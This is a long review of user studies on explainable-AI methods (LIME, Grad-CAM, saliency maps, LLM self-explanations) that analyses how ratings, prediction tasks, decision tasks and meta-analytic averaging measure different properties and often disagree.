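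$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which leaves only the regions that count in favour of the class. The heatmap is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the human experiments. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that shows fine detail but looks almost the same for every class. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM. Participants saw combined images like these but never the coarse heatmap by itself, so the results do not directly apply to plain Grad-CAM.

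The first experiment tested whether people could tell which class a visualisation was explaining. The researchers took photos containing two kinds of object, such as a cat and a dog, and made a visualisation for each kind. They showed the visualisations, without the original photo, to 43 Mechanical Turk workers and asked, "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?" The test covered 90 pairs of image and category and four methods, with nine answers per visualisation. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Adding Grad-CAM to Deconvolution, another fine-grained method, raised accuracy from 53.33% to 60.37%, according to the later journal version of *Grad-CAM* (2016). Guessing would give 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM was a clear improvement, but workers using it were still wrong nearly two times in five.

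Selvaraju and colleagues accurately call this property class discrimination. In the terms used for other user studies, it is part of the comprehensibility of the explanation, not of the model. The right answer was the category the researchers had chosen to visualise, and workers did not have to predict anything about the network's behaviour. A program that cut the named object out of the photo would probably have scored close to 100% without explaining the network.

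The trust experiment compared AlexNet with VGG-16, which is more accurate (a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20 on the dataset used). The researchers used only images that both networks had labelled correctly, so that workers could not identify the better network from its answers. They showed 54 workers one visualisation from each network and the name of the predicted object, again without the photo. The workers then had to "rate the reliability of the models relative to each other" on a five-point scale. A score of +2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, +1 slightly more reliable, and 0 equally reliable, while negative scores favoured AlexNet.

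VGG-16 received an average score of 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues describe 1.27 as closer to "clearly more reliable". It is closer than 1.00, but still much nearer to "slightly more reliable". In a shorter workshop version, also called *Grad-CAM* (2016), they write simply that workers scored VGG-16 as clearly more reliable. They report the averages without a margin of error, so it is hard to know how much the difference of 0.27 means.

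This experiment measured perceived reliability, and the researchers treated a higher score as better because they knew that VGG-16 was the more accurate network. Workers may have rated it higher because they recognised that it was using better evidence, or because its visualisations looked cleaner. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons because it compared only one pair of networks. Testing a pair in which the less accurate network produced the cleaner visualisations would help.

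### What "trust" means in each experiment

| Experiment | Property the authors name | What the researchers recorded | Property the task measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: choosing a classifier | Trust in a model | Share of workers who chose the better classifier | Usefulness |
| LIME: removing words | Making a classifier trustworthy | The classifier's accuracy on new web pages | Usefulness |
| LIME: husky and wolf, question about trust | Trust in a model | Number of people who said they trusted a bad classifier | Trust, as stated |
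| LIME: husky and wolf, question about features | Insight | Number of people who mentioned the snow | Comprehensibility of the model, demonstrated |
| Grad-CAM: naming the category | Class discrimination | Share of correct answers | Comprehensibility of the explanation, demonstrated |
| Grad-CAM: comparing two networks | Trust | Average rating from −2 to +2 | Perceived relative reliability, which is close to trust |

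Success meant lower trust in the husky experiment but a higher score in the Grad-CAM experiment. A reader who wanted to know which method "increases trust" more would have to compare a fall of seven people out of 27 with a rise of 0.27 points on a rating scale, and no conversion could make these figures comparable.

Grad-CAM's test of trust most closely matches LIME's test of choosing a classifier, since both check whether people favour the model that the researchers know to be better. But the published Grad-CAM averages do not show how many ratings favoured VGG-16. An average of 1.27 could come from 100 ratings of which 73 were +1 and 27 were +2, all favouring the better network. It could also come from 80 ratings of +2, seven of −1 and 13 of −2, with one in five favouring the worse network. Even if those counts were available, a difference in the workers' success could be due to the task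 rather than the explanation method. The LIME workers had the original texts and could read the words behind each decision, while the Grad-CAM workers saw only a pair of pictures.

Readers of the LIME paper can also disagree about which of its experiments tested trust. Ribeiro and colleagues use "trust" for the choice between classifiers, but *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, lists only the husky experiment as measuring trust or reliance. The review's classification better fits the definition of trust as an attitude, since only the husky experiment asked participants about their trust.

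Ribeiro et al. and Selvaraju et al. nevertheless compare well with many later papers. Both describe their tasks, materials and scoring in enough detail for a reader to work out what each experiment measured, although the review found the exact interface of the husky experiment unclear. Both also tested fidelity separately, without relying on participants' opinions. LIME recovered over 90% of the important features in simple classifiers where these were known. Guided Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.261 with maps made by covering parts of the image and recording the change in the network's score, compared with 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation.

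Later researchers kept the side-by-side format but often changed the question. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) asked 13 people to choose the map that "best described the object" and counted their votes as trust in the model. *DExT* (2022) asked participants to rate, on a scale from −2 to +2, which of two robots gave the better explanation, not which was more reliable.

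## Experiments in which ratings, prediction and decisions disagreed

The experiments on LIME and Grad-CAM show that researchers can use one word for different measures, but not whether the difference matters in practice. If the explanations that people rated highly also helped them predict a model and make better decisions, researchers could use the cheapest measure. Two experiments from 2020 tested this by applying several measures to the same explanations, and in both the conclusion depended on the measure.

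### Ratings and predictions

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared participants' ratings of explanations with their ability to predict a model's output. The study used two neural networks. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from tabular records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

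Each test covered one kind of data and one of five methods, including LIME. Anchor gives a rule, such as that the presence of a certain word nearly always leads to the same output. Prototype shows the most similar case the network has learned, and Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that would flip the output. Composite combines LIME with the other three.

Forward simulation is often too easy when participants see an explanation of the very input they are tested on, because it can give away the answer. LIME's explanations, for example, include the predicted output. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of examples and tested participants on another, in four rounds:

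1. Participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The difference in accuracy between the two prediction rounds is the estimated effect of the explanations. Hase and Bansal also chose the inputs so that the network was wrong on half of them, so a participant who always gave the true label would score only 50%.

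They also changed counterfactual simulation. They showed participants an input, its output and an edited version of the input, and asked them to predict the output for the edited version rather than say which edit would change the output. Participants answered first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The edit changed the output half the time.

While viewing the explanations, participants also rated them from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The study measured both reported comprehensibility, through these ratings, and demonstrated comprehensibility, through the predictions.

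| Method | Change on reviews | Change on tabular data | Change in forward simulation | Change in counterfactual simulation | Rating, reviews | Rating, tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
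| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

The changes are in percentage points. The first two columns of changes combine both kinds of simulation, and the next two combine both kinds of data, so each prediction counts twice in the table. Only the changes for LIME on tabular data (p = .014) and Prototype in counterfactual simulation (p = .032) are statistically significant. Even these are uncertain, because with 20 comparisons, about one would be expected to fall below p = .05 by chance if no method helped.

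The highest-rated method was sometimes the one that improved accuracy most, as LIME did on tabular data. But LIME also had the highest rating on reviews, where accuracy rose by only one point. The Composite method had the second-highest rating on both, yet it barely improved accuracy on tabular data. Prototype had the lowest rating on tabular data, although it was the only method with a clear effect in counterfactual simulation.

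One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can seem good without helping anyone predict. The network labelled the review positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". Participants had to predict whether the label would change when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed. Anchor's rule applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave participants no information about the edited review. A participant could reasonably accept the rule as a reason for the original label and still have to guess. The label changed, and across all the methods only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

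Hase and Bansal also tested whether a higher rating for an explanation made a correct prediction more likely. On reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. On tabular data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both ranges include zero, so they found no evidence that ratings predict accuracy, but they acknowledge that they "have not shown that there is no association". The study was too small to rule out a five-point increase in accuracy for each step on the scale, which would add up to a difference of about 30 points between explanations rated 1 and 7.

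The outcome they used may also hide part of the relationship. They compared ratings with whether the final answer was correct, not with whether the explanation had improved it. Participants can answer easy items correctly even when the explanation is useless, and such items would weaken any link between ratings and accuracy.

Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, found a sharper conflict between ratings and prediction. They adapted the forward simulation design for programs that detect text written by language models. Their 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, saw explanations from LIME, Anchor or SHAP, which, like LIME, scores words by their influence. Participants gave LIME the highest ratings on all three questions, including whether the explanation would help them do better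 in the next round. In that round, accuracy at predicting the detector's output with LIME fell from 74.1% to 64.4% (p = .006). The small gains with SHAP and Anchor could easily be due to chance.

LIME also did badly on one of the study's functional metrics. The researchers combined sentences written by people with sentences written by a language model, then checked whether the highest-scoring word came from the kind of text the detector had reported. LIME passed 54.6% of the time, compared with 69.2% for SHAP and 56.5% for random scores.

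This is better evidence of a conflict than a correlation near zero would be, because participants expected LIME to help and then did worse. The result is probably less certain than the p-value suggests, since the test treats every answer as independent and answers from the same person tend to be similar. It is also unclear why participants rated LIME highly. Its explanations showed only ten words, while SHAP scored every word in the document, so participants may have preferred the shorter display rather than LIME's choice of words.

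### Predictions and decisions

Ratings may mislead because they are opinions, but a prediction task can also be a poor substitute for the task people will do with the system. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this with photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four photos of plates that the AI classed as similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Each participant saw 12 plates with each kind of explanation.

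In the prediction task, participants saw the plate's true fat content and the explanation, and answered the question "What will the AI decide?" In the decision task, participants had to judge the plate themselves without seeing its true fat content. The researchers kept the data from 183 people for the prediction task and 102 for the decision task. Of those 102, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation and 18 had no AI.

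| Measure | Prediction task, similar plates | Prediction task, ingredients | Decision task, similar plates | Decision task, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI made an error | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

In the last row, participants answered the prediction task correctly if they foresaw the AI's error, and the decision task correctly if they avoided copying it.

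Participants in the prediction task were correct 64% of the time with each kind of explanation, so a researcher who ran only that task and measured accuracy would conclude that the two kinds were equally good. Participants rated the similar plates higher on trust and preference after the prediction task. After the decision task they rated the ingredients higher, even though those who saw the similar plates were better at rejecting bad recommendations.

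This advantage applied only when the AI was wrong. When it was right, participants gave the correct answer 78% of the time with similar plates and 81% with ingredients, which is not a significant difference. The difference over all plates together was not significant either. Participants therefore preferred the explanations that made them worse at catching the AI's errors, though not significantly worse at the task overall. Catching errors may be the main reason for having a person check the AI.

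Buçinca and colleagues suggest that mental effort explains the difference between the tasks. Participants cannot predict the AI's answer without studying the explanation, so they prefer the kind that is easier to use, and they rated the lists of ingredients as more demanding in the prediction task. When people make their own decisions, they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and a list of ingredients may make the AI look competent.

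Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud during the decision task. Eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that speaking made them pay more attention to the explanations. This is plausible, but these participants were mostly graduate students whom the researchers met in person, while the others were online workers, so the difference could also be due to who took part.

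The two tasks also differed in other ways. Participants saw the true fat content only in the prediction task, while the explanations indicated the AI's answer only in the decision task. Different people did each task, for different pay. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But the repeated experiments kept these differences between the tasks, so they do not show which difference reversed the preference.

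The prediction task also lacked one of Hase and Bansal's safeguards. Participants scored 64%, but they could have scored 75% by ignoring the explanation and always giving the true answer, because they knew the true fat content and the AI was right 75% of the time. The equal scores for the two kinds of explanation are therefore weak evidence that the two conveyed the AI's reasoning equally well. A prediction task with more AI errors might have shown a difference, and its results might then have matched those of the decision task.

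### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can write explanations of their own answers that usually read well, so it is especially important to know whether people's opinions of an explanation can replace a test of what they learn from it.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) adapted counterfactual simulation to language models' explanations of their own answers. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it gave a false impression of how the model would answer a related question.

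The researchers used language models to write follow-up questions for each explanation. For yes-or-no questions, human annotators then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each follow-up. If it did, the researchers compared that answer with the model's own:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{follow-ups where the implied answer matched the model's answer}}{\text{follow-ups where the explanation implied an answer}}$$

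Average precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. It was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer (chain of thought) or justified the answer afterwards. Precision measures whether an explanation agrees with the model's other answers, but not how much the explanation helped in predicting them, because nobody predicted the answers without it.

Other annotators' ratings of plausibility had almost no relationship with precision. Chen and colleagues compared four explanations for each question and found an average rank correlation of 0.021, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Noisy ratings could produce a low correlation even if the underlying relationship were strong, so the researchers also measured how well annotators agreed with each other about plausibility. That correlation was 0.376, and they conclude that noise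 cannot explain the result.

A standard formula supports them. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result, from 0 to 1, and

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of ratings} \times \text{reliability of precision}}$$

If the ratings had a reliability of 0.376 and the precision scores only 0.1, an observed correlation of 0.021 would imply a true correlation of about 0.11, which is still weak.

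A better objection is that the study covered a narrow range of explanations. All four explanations of each question came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose average precision did not differ much. In a separate check, the researchers made a model justify answers that it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Annotators would probably have found many of these explanations implausible too, because the explanations defended wrong answers. Plausibility might therefore help researchers identify terrible explanations but not choose between two decent ones, which is what they usually need to do when they compare explanation methods.

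In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without an explanation and then with one. Their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700.

Hong and Roth describe this as a measurable gain in accuracy, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The change in confidence is much larger. Confidence is not a rating of the explanation, so the study does not repeat Chen and colleagues' test, but it shows a similar danger, because a researcher who recorded only confidence would have reported a large benefit. The volunteers' written reasons suggest how this can happen. One volunteer concluded from a comparison between mail carriers and more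 dangerous jobs that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that is persuasive but does not determine the model's next answer.

The change in accuracy also varied with how the researchers had altered the original question to make the follow-up, from a loss of two points to a gain of six. Researchers who tested only one type of follow-up could therefore have concluded that the explanations helped or that they did slight harm. However, with 100 questions of each type, these differences could be due to chance.

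### Newer models and simulated participants

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and there seems to be no human study yet that compares people's ratings with their predictions for a model from 2025 or 2026. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested a related skill, whether people can identify which steps in a model's reasoning depend on which. Its 80 participants were right 29% of the time, just above chance. This suggests that people can misunderstand reasoning that looks easy to follow, but the participants did not predict the models' answers to new questions.

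Studies of newer models mostly use other language models, called simulators, in place of human participants. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) covers two models, including Qwen3.5-397B, and five simulators, up to Opus 4.8. The models' ordinary explanations did not help any simulator predict their behaviour. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the new explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and they helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate.

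In a later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether better writing made explanations more useful. They began with a method that identifies the most influential sentence in a passage. Inserting this sentence into a fixed template raised the share of the model's answers that a simulator predicted exactly by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the same kind of evidence more fluently, the share rose by only about 2 points.

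Chain-of-thought explanations produced the largest gains, of 18 to 24 points. Reasoning written by Llama raised the simulator's accuracy by 24 points when it predicted Llama's own answers and by 18 points when it predicted other models' answers. Much of the reasoning must therefore have helped the simulator with the question itself, not with how Llama in particular would answer it. A good prediction score is thus not always evidence that an explanation describes the model it came from.

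It is unclear how well these results apply to people. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about yes-or-no questions nearly as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But in the study with 28 volunteers, the simulator's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The tasks may explain the difference, since annotators judged what an explanation implied, while volunteers guessed what the model would do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also notes that a simulator can bypass the explanation. One that already knows how similar models answer could score well regardless of the explanation.

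### Cases in which the measures agree

These experiments don't show that ratings, predictions and decisions are unrelated. In the meals study, ratings and decisions both favoured giving explanations, although the ratings were a poor guide to which kind was better at exposing errors. People who saw explanations along with the AI's recommendation trusted the AI more, found it more helpful and said they understood it better than people who saw only the recommendation. They also made the correct decision more often, 74% of the time against 68%.

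Understanding and prediction can also be closely related. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants whose idea of an algorithm's goal fully matched the real one predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy, and those with a close match reached 90%. But 8% of participants scored at least 80% with little or no match. The study tested algorithms rather than explanation methods, but it suggests that people who understand a system can usually predict its behaviour, and that some people can predict it well with a wrong idea of its goal.

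Researchers can reasonably use a measure that is easier to collect in place of one that is harder to collect if they have checked that the two agree for the comparison they want to make. The check needs to apply both measures to the same explanations, with enough participants to detect a relationship and explanations that vary about as much as those the researchers plan to compare. It also needs a realistic task. In the meals study, participants' preference reversed between the two experiments even though both used the same plates and nearly the same explanations.

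## Comparing methods when studies measure different properties

Readers usually want to know which explanation method to use, so they have to compare results from different teams. This is easy if the same method does best on every measure. But if the ranking depends on the measure, two teams can reach different conclusions about the best method simply because one used questionnaires and the other used a prediction task.

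### Three saliency methods under three kinds of measure

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation on the same network, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The final sample was 168 people with degrees in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from only one method.

For each of 12 classes, participants saw three photos with saliency maps and estimated what percentage of the class the network classified correctly. They then predicted which of six more photos it would classify correctly. Both tasks are close to forward simulation, so they measure demonstrated comprehensibility. At the end, participants answered questionnaires, including eight items from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale. The researchers also computed seven functional metrics for the maps.

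| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps, from 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier, from 1 to 5 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photos | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Fidelity: insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
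| Fidelity: deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Fidelity: monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Complexity: sparseness (lower is better) | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Complexity: entropy (lower is better) | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Robustness: average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |
| Localisation: energy pointing game (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

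The questionnaires showed no reliable differences. For satisfaction, the confidence intervals rule out a gap of more than about a third of a point between Grad-CAM and either other method.

Participants who used Grad-CAM estimated accuracy better than those who used Guided Backpropagation (p = .03) or LIME (p < .01). They also made fewer errors about single photos than the LIME group, but their lead over the Guided Backpropagation group could be due to chance. The Guided Backpropagation and LIME groups did not differ reliably on either task.

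Guided Backpropagation had the best average score on four of the seven metrics, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one, but Kares and colleagues did not test whether the differences were significant. A team that ran only the questionnaires would have called the methods equal, one that ran only the tasks would have recommended Grad-CAM, and one that computed only the metrics would probably have chosen Guided Backpropagation.

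The Grad-CAM result is somewhat more credible because the researchers had predicted, before collecting data, that Guided Backpropagation would do best on both questionnaires and tasks. But they showed each method in its usual format, with the photo clearly visible behind the Grad-CAM map, faint behind the LIME map and absent behind the Guided Backpropagation map. Although the original photo appeared above every map, participants in the Grad-CAM group had less work matching the map to the photo. No group worked without maps, so the study can't show whether any of the methods helped.

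The study's design may also explain why satisfaction did not differ. A participant who has seen only LIME cannot know that Grad-CAM would have been easier to use. Kares and colleagues contrast their result with a 2022 study by Khadivpour and colleagues, whose participants ranked the methods and preferred Grad-CAM to LIME. Ranking requires participants to choose between methods, whereas two separate groups can give different methods the same rating.

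Self-reports were also a poor guide to overall performance. After the instructions and two practice rounds, 96% of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with saliency maps. Participants then got 37% to 40% of their predictions about single photos wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Disagreement between fidelity metrics

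The count of four metrics out of seven depends on which metrics the researchers included. Of the seven, three measure fidelity, two measure complexity, one measures robustness and one measures localisation. Guided Backpropagation came first on two of the fidelity metrics and last on the third. The three methods ranked in opposite orders on the two complexity metrics.

Deletion blacks out the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest and measures how far the network's confidence falls. Insertion starts with a blurred photo, restores the same pixels and measures how far confidence rises. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, point out that both metrics use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels, so two maps that look very different to a participant can get identical scores. They also point out that the altered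 images are unlike any the network was trained on, so it may react to the black patches or the blur as well as to the missing evidence. When they compared six kinds of map for one network, the kind with the best deletion score came fourth on insertion.

Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness to the model matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive. They also describe its maps as highlighting mostly edges. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some saliency methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data, and they compared this to edge detection, which needs no model. Auditors should therefore apply Adebayo and colleagues' tests before relying on Guided Backpropagation's deletion score.

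Kares and colleagues also tested whether participants made better estimates for classes whose maps had better scores. Of the 21 combinations of method and metric, five had a significant relationship in the expected direction and seven had one in the opposite direction. For LIME, participants' estimates tended to be better for classes with better deletion scores but worse for classes with better insertion scores.

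This analysis is weaker than its p-values suggest, because each combination includes only 12 classes and the statistical model accounts for differences between participants but not between classes. If everyone misjudged one class because the network was unusually bad at it, any metric that happened to be high for that class would seem to be associated with poor estimates.

### Fidelity scores and the ability to predict a model

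Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger test of whether fidelity scores can stand in for a study with people. They compared six saliency methods on three datasets, with about 240 participants per dataset and about 30 in each group. Participants studied five images with the network's outputs and the maps, then predicted the outputs for seven new images without maps. They did this three times. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had trained without maps:

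$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with the maps}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}}$$

Colin and colleagues then combined the results of the three rounds into one score, which they call usefulness. A score above 1 means that the maps helped. However, the task is forward simulation, which other researchers use to measure understanding.

The first dataset was a version of LIME's huskies and wolves, and the network trained on it relied on the background. The second contained leaves from two plant families that people cannot easily tell apart by shape. The third contained kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. Asterisks mark scores significantly better than those from training without maps.

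| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The methods' ranking changed even though the property and the measure stayed the same. Saliency, which marks the pixels where a tiny change would most affect the output, tied for last on the huskies and for first on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's suit a network that uses a large feature like the background, while finer maps suit one that uses the veins or edges of a leaf.

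This is plausible, but the reversal is smaller than it sounds. On the leaves, five of the six methods scored between 1.10 and 1.13. Integrated Gradients has an asterisk at 1.11 and Grad-CAM has none at 1.10, but this is hardly evidence that either is better. The firmer result is that Grad-CAM had a large advantage on the huskies and none on the leaves.

None of the methods helped people with the foxes. Colin and colleagues argue that a map that marks only locations helps little when two animals look alike there. They measured this similarity and suggest that maps stop being useful above a certain level. But in their data, the maps from Integrated Gradients helped people with the leaves, even though the marked parts of the leaves were slightly more similar (0.411) than the marked parts of the foxes were with any method (at most 0.410).

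Neither deletion nor two other fidelity metrics predicted which methods would help people. In the husky and leaf tasks, the least useful methods scored among the best on deletion. Colin and colleagues conclude that focusing too heavily on fidelity seems to reduce usefulness.

Six methods are too few to support that conclusion. With six points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected. The metrics may also measure fidelity poorly, as Gomez and colleagues' criticisms suggest. The result is still a good reason not to use a deletion score as evidence that people will understand a model. It is much weaker evidence about fidelity itself, which Baer and colleagues tested more directly by controlling it.

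### Averaging results across properties

Reviewers who combine studies numerically usually convert each result into a standardised mean difference:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean score with method X} - \text{mean score with method Y}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Standardizing the scores removes their units, so reviewers can include a five-point rating and a percentage of correct predictions in the same calculation. They can do this even if the two scores measure different things.

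Consider two invented studies. In study A, participants rate their satisfaction at 4.0 with method X and 3.4 with method Y. The standard deviation is 1, so *d* = +0.6. In study B, participants predict the model's output correctly 62% of the time with X and 65% with Y. The standard deviation is 15 points, so *d* = −0.2. A reviewer who gives the studies equal weight gets

$$\frac{0.6 + (-0.2)}{2} = +0.2$$

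and reports that X is slightly better. But +0.2 describes neither property. People were considerably more satisfied with X and slightly worse at predicting the model with it. A company that wants satisfied users would underestimate X, and an auditor who needs to anticipate the model's behaviour would choose the wrong method.

The average also depends on how many studies use each measure. If three studies found +0.6 on satisfaction and one found −0.2 on prediction, the average would be +0.4. With one satisfaction study and three prediction studies, it would be zero. Satisfaction questionnaires are cheaper to run than prediction tasks, so the average will probably favour whichever method people like.

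A high *I*² is a warning sign for reviewers. This statistic estimates how much of the variation between results exceeds what chance would produce. If each invented study had 50 people per group, *I*² would be about 87%, which is very high. Reviewers usually respond by using a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from study to study. Here the model would give an interval of roughly −0.6 to +1.0 around the average, and the reviewer would report no reliable difference between X and Y, although study A had found one. A high *I*² shows that the results disagree, but not that the studies measured different properties. Reviewers can learn that only if the papers make clear which property each study measured.

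Averaging different measures is sometimes reasonable. Teachers average marks from several exams because they think the exams reflect a common ability. This reasoning requires measures that tend to agree, and the evidence does not support that for ratings and prediction. Someone choosing a method could also decide in advance that satisfaction counts for a third and prediction for two thirds, but they would need the result for each measure to apply those weights, so reviewers would still have to report the results separately.

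Reviewers who only count positive results also face the problem that studies measure different properties. According to Kares and colleagues, Rong and colleagues' review found a positive effect on trust in only about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation or a placebo. Since that review counts both attitudes and behaviour as trust, this figure may combine different success rates for each.

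Even a single experiment can be hard to classify in a review. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that saliency maps helped participants notice some of the features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images. Noticing features and predicting outputs are both ways of demonstrating comprehensibility, so a reviewer who records only whether a method "improved understanding" could justify either a yes or a no.

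### How reviewers have chosen their outcomes

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps without averaging their results. It excludes ratings of trust, usability and preference, and divides the remaining studies by task. In AI-focused tasks, people look for the AI's biases or predict what it will do. In image-focused tasks, they classify the image themselves with the AI's help.

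The division matters because the maps helped in different circumstances. In AI-focused tasks, they helped mostly when the AI was wrong, while in image-focused tasks the benefits were less common and occurred mostly when the AI was right. Müller also found that the choice of explanation method had surprisingly little effect on performance, so which saliency method to use may be one of the less important factors.

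The review excludes measures of "understanding" but includes tasks in which people predict the AI's output, which Rong and colleagues class as understanding. So someone comparing the two reviews would have to compare the tasks rather than the labels.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) averages results across studies for only one outcome, the accuracy of people's decisions. It uses the decision task from the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and leaves out the prediction task, which avoids the mistake in the invented example.

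They began with 393 articles, of which 33 met their basic criteria, and could use only nine. They kept only experiments that used classification tasks, measured average accuracy, and put different people in each condition, since people who try several conditions may improve with practice. They also had to exclude studies that lacked necessary information, such as the sample size or the spread of the scores, even after emailing authors to ask for it.

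| AI with explanations compared with | Comparisons | Participants | Average *d* | 95% confidence interval | Range expected for the true effect in another study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without explanations | 11 | 999 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 | −0.59 to 0.74 |
| No AI | 33 | 5,083 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 | −0.54 to 1.71 |

The abstract reports a "statistically positive impact of XAI on users' performance", which refers to the second row. Schemmer and colleagues attribute this gain to some form of AI advice rather than to explanations specifically. The first row isolates the contribution of the explanations and shows no reliable effect. Explanations could still help substantially in some settings and do substantial harm in others, since the last column allows for both.

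Even though the average covers only one outcome, not everything in it is comparable. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence ratings, which tell users how sure the AI is, as explanations. Two of the 11 comparisons in the first row tested only such ratings, and together they carry about 20% of the weight. Removing them while keeping the other weights in proportion would raise the average only to about 0.09, so including them hardly affects the conclusion. However, including them means that the conclusion is not only about explanations of why the AI produced its output, since confidence ratings do not give a reason.

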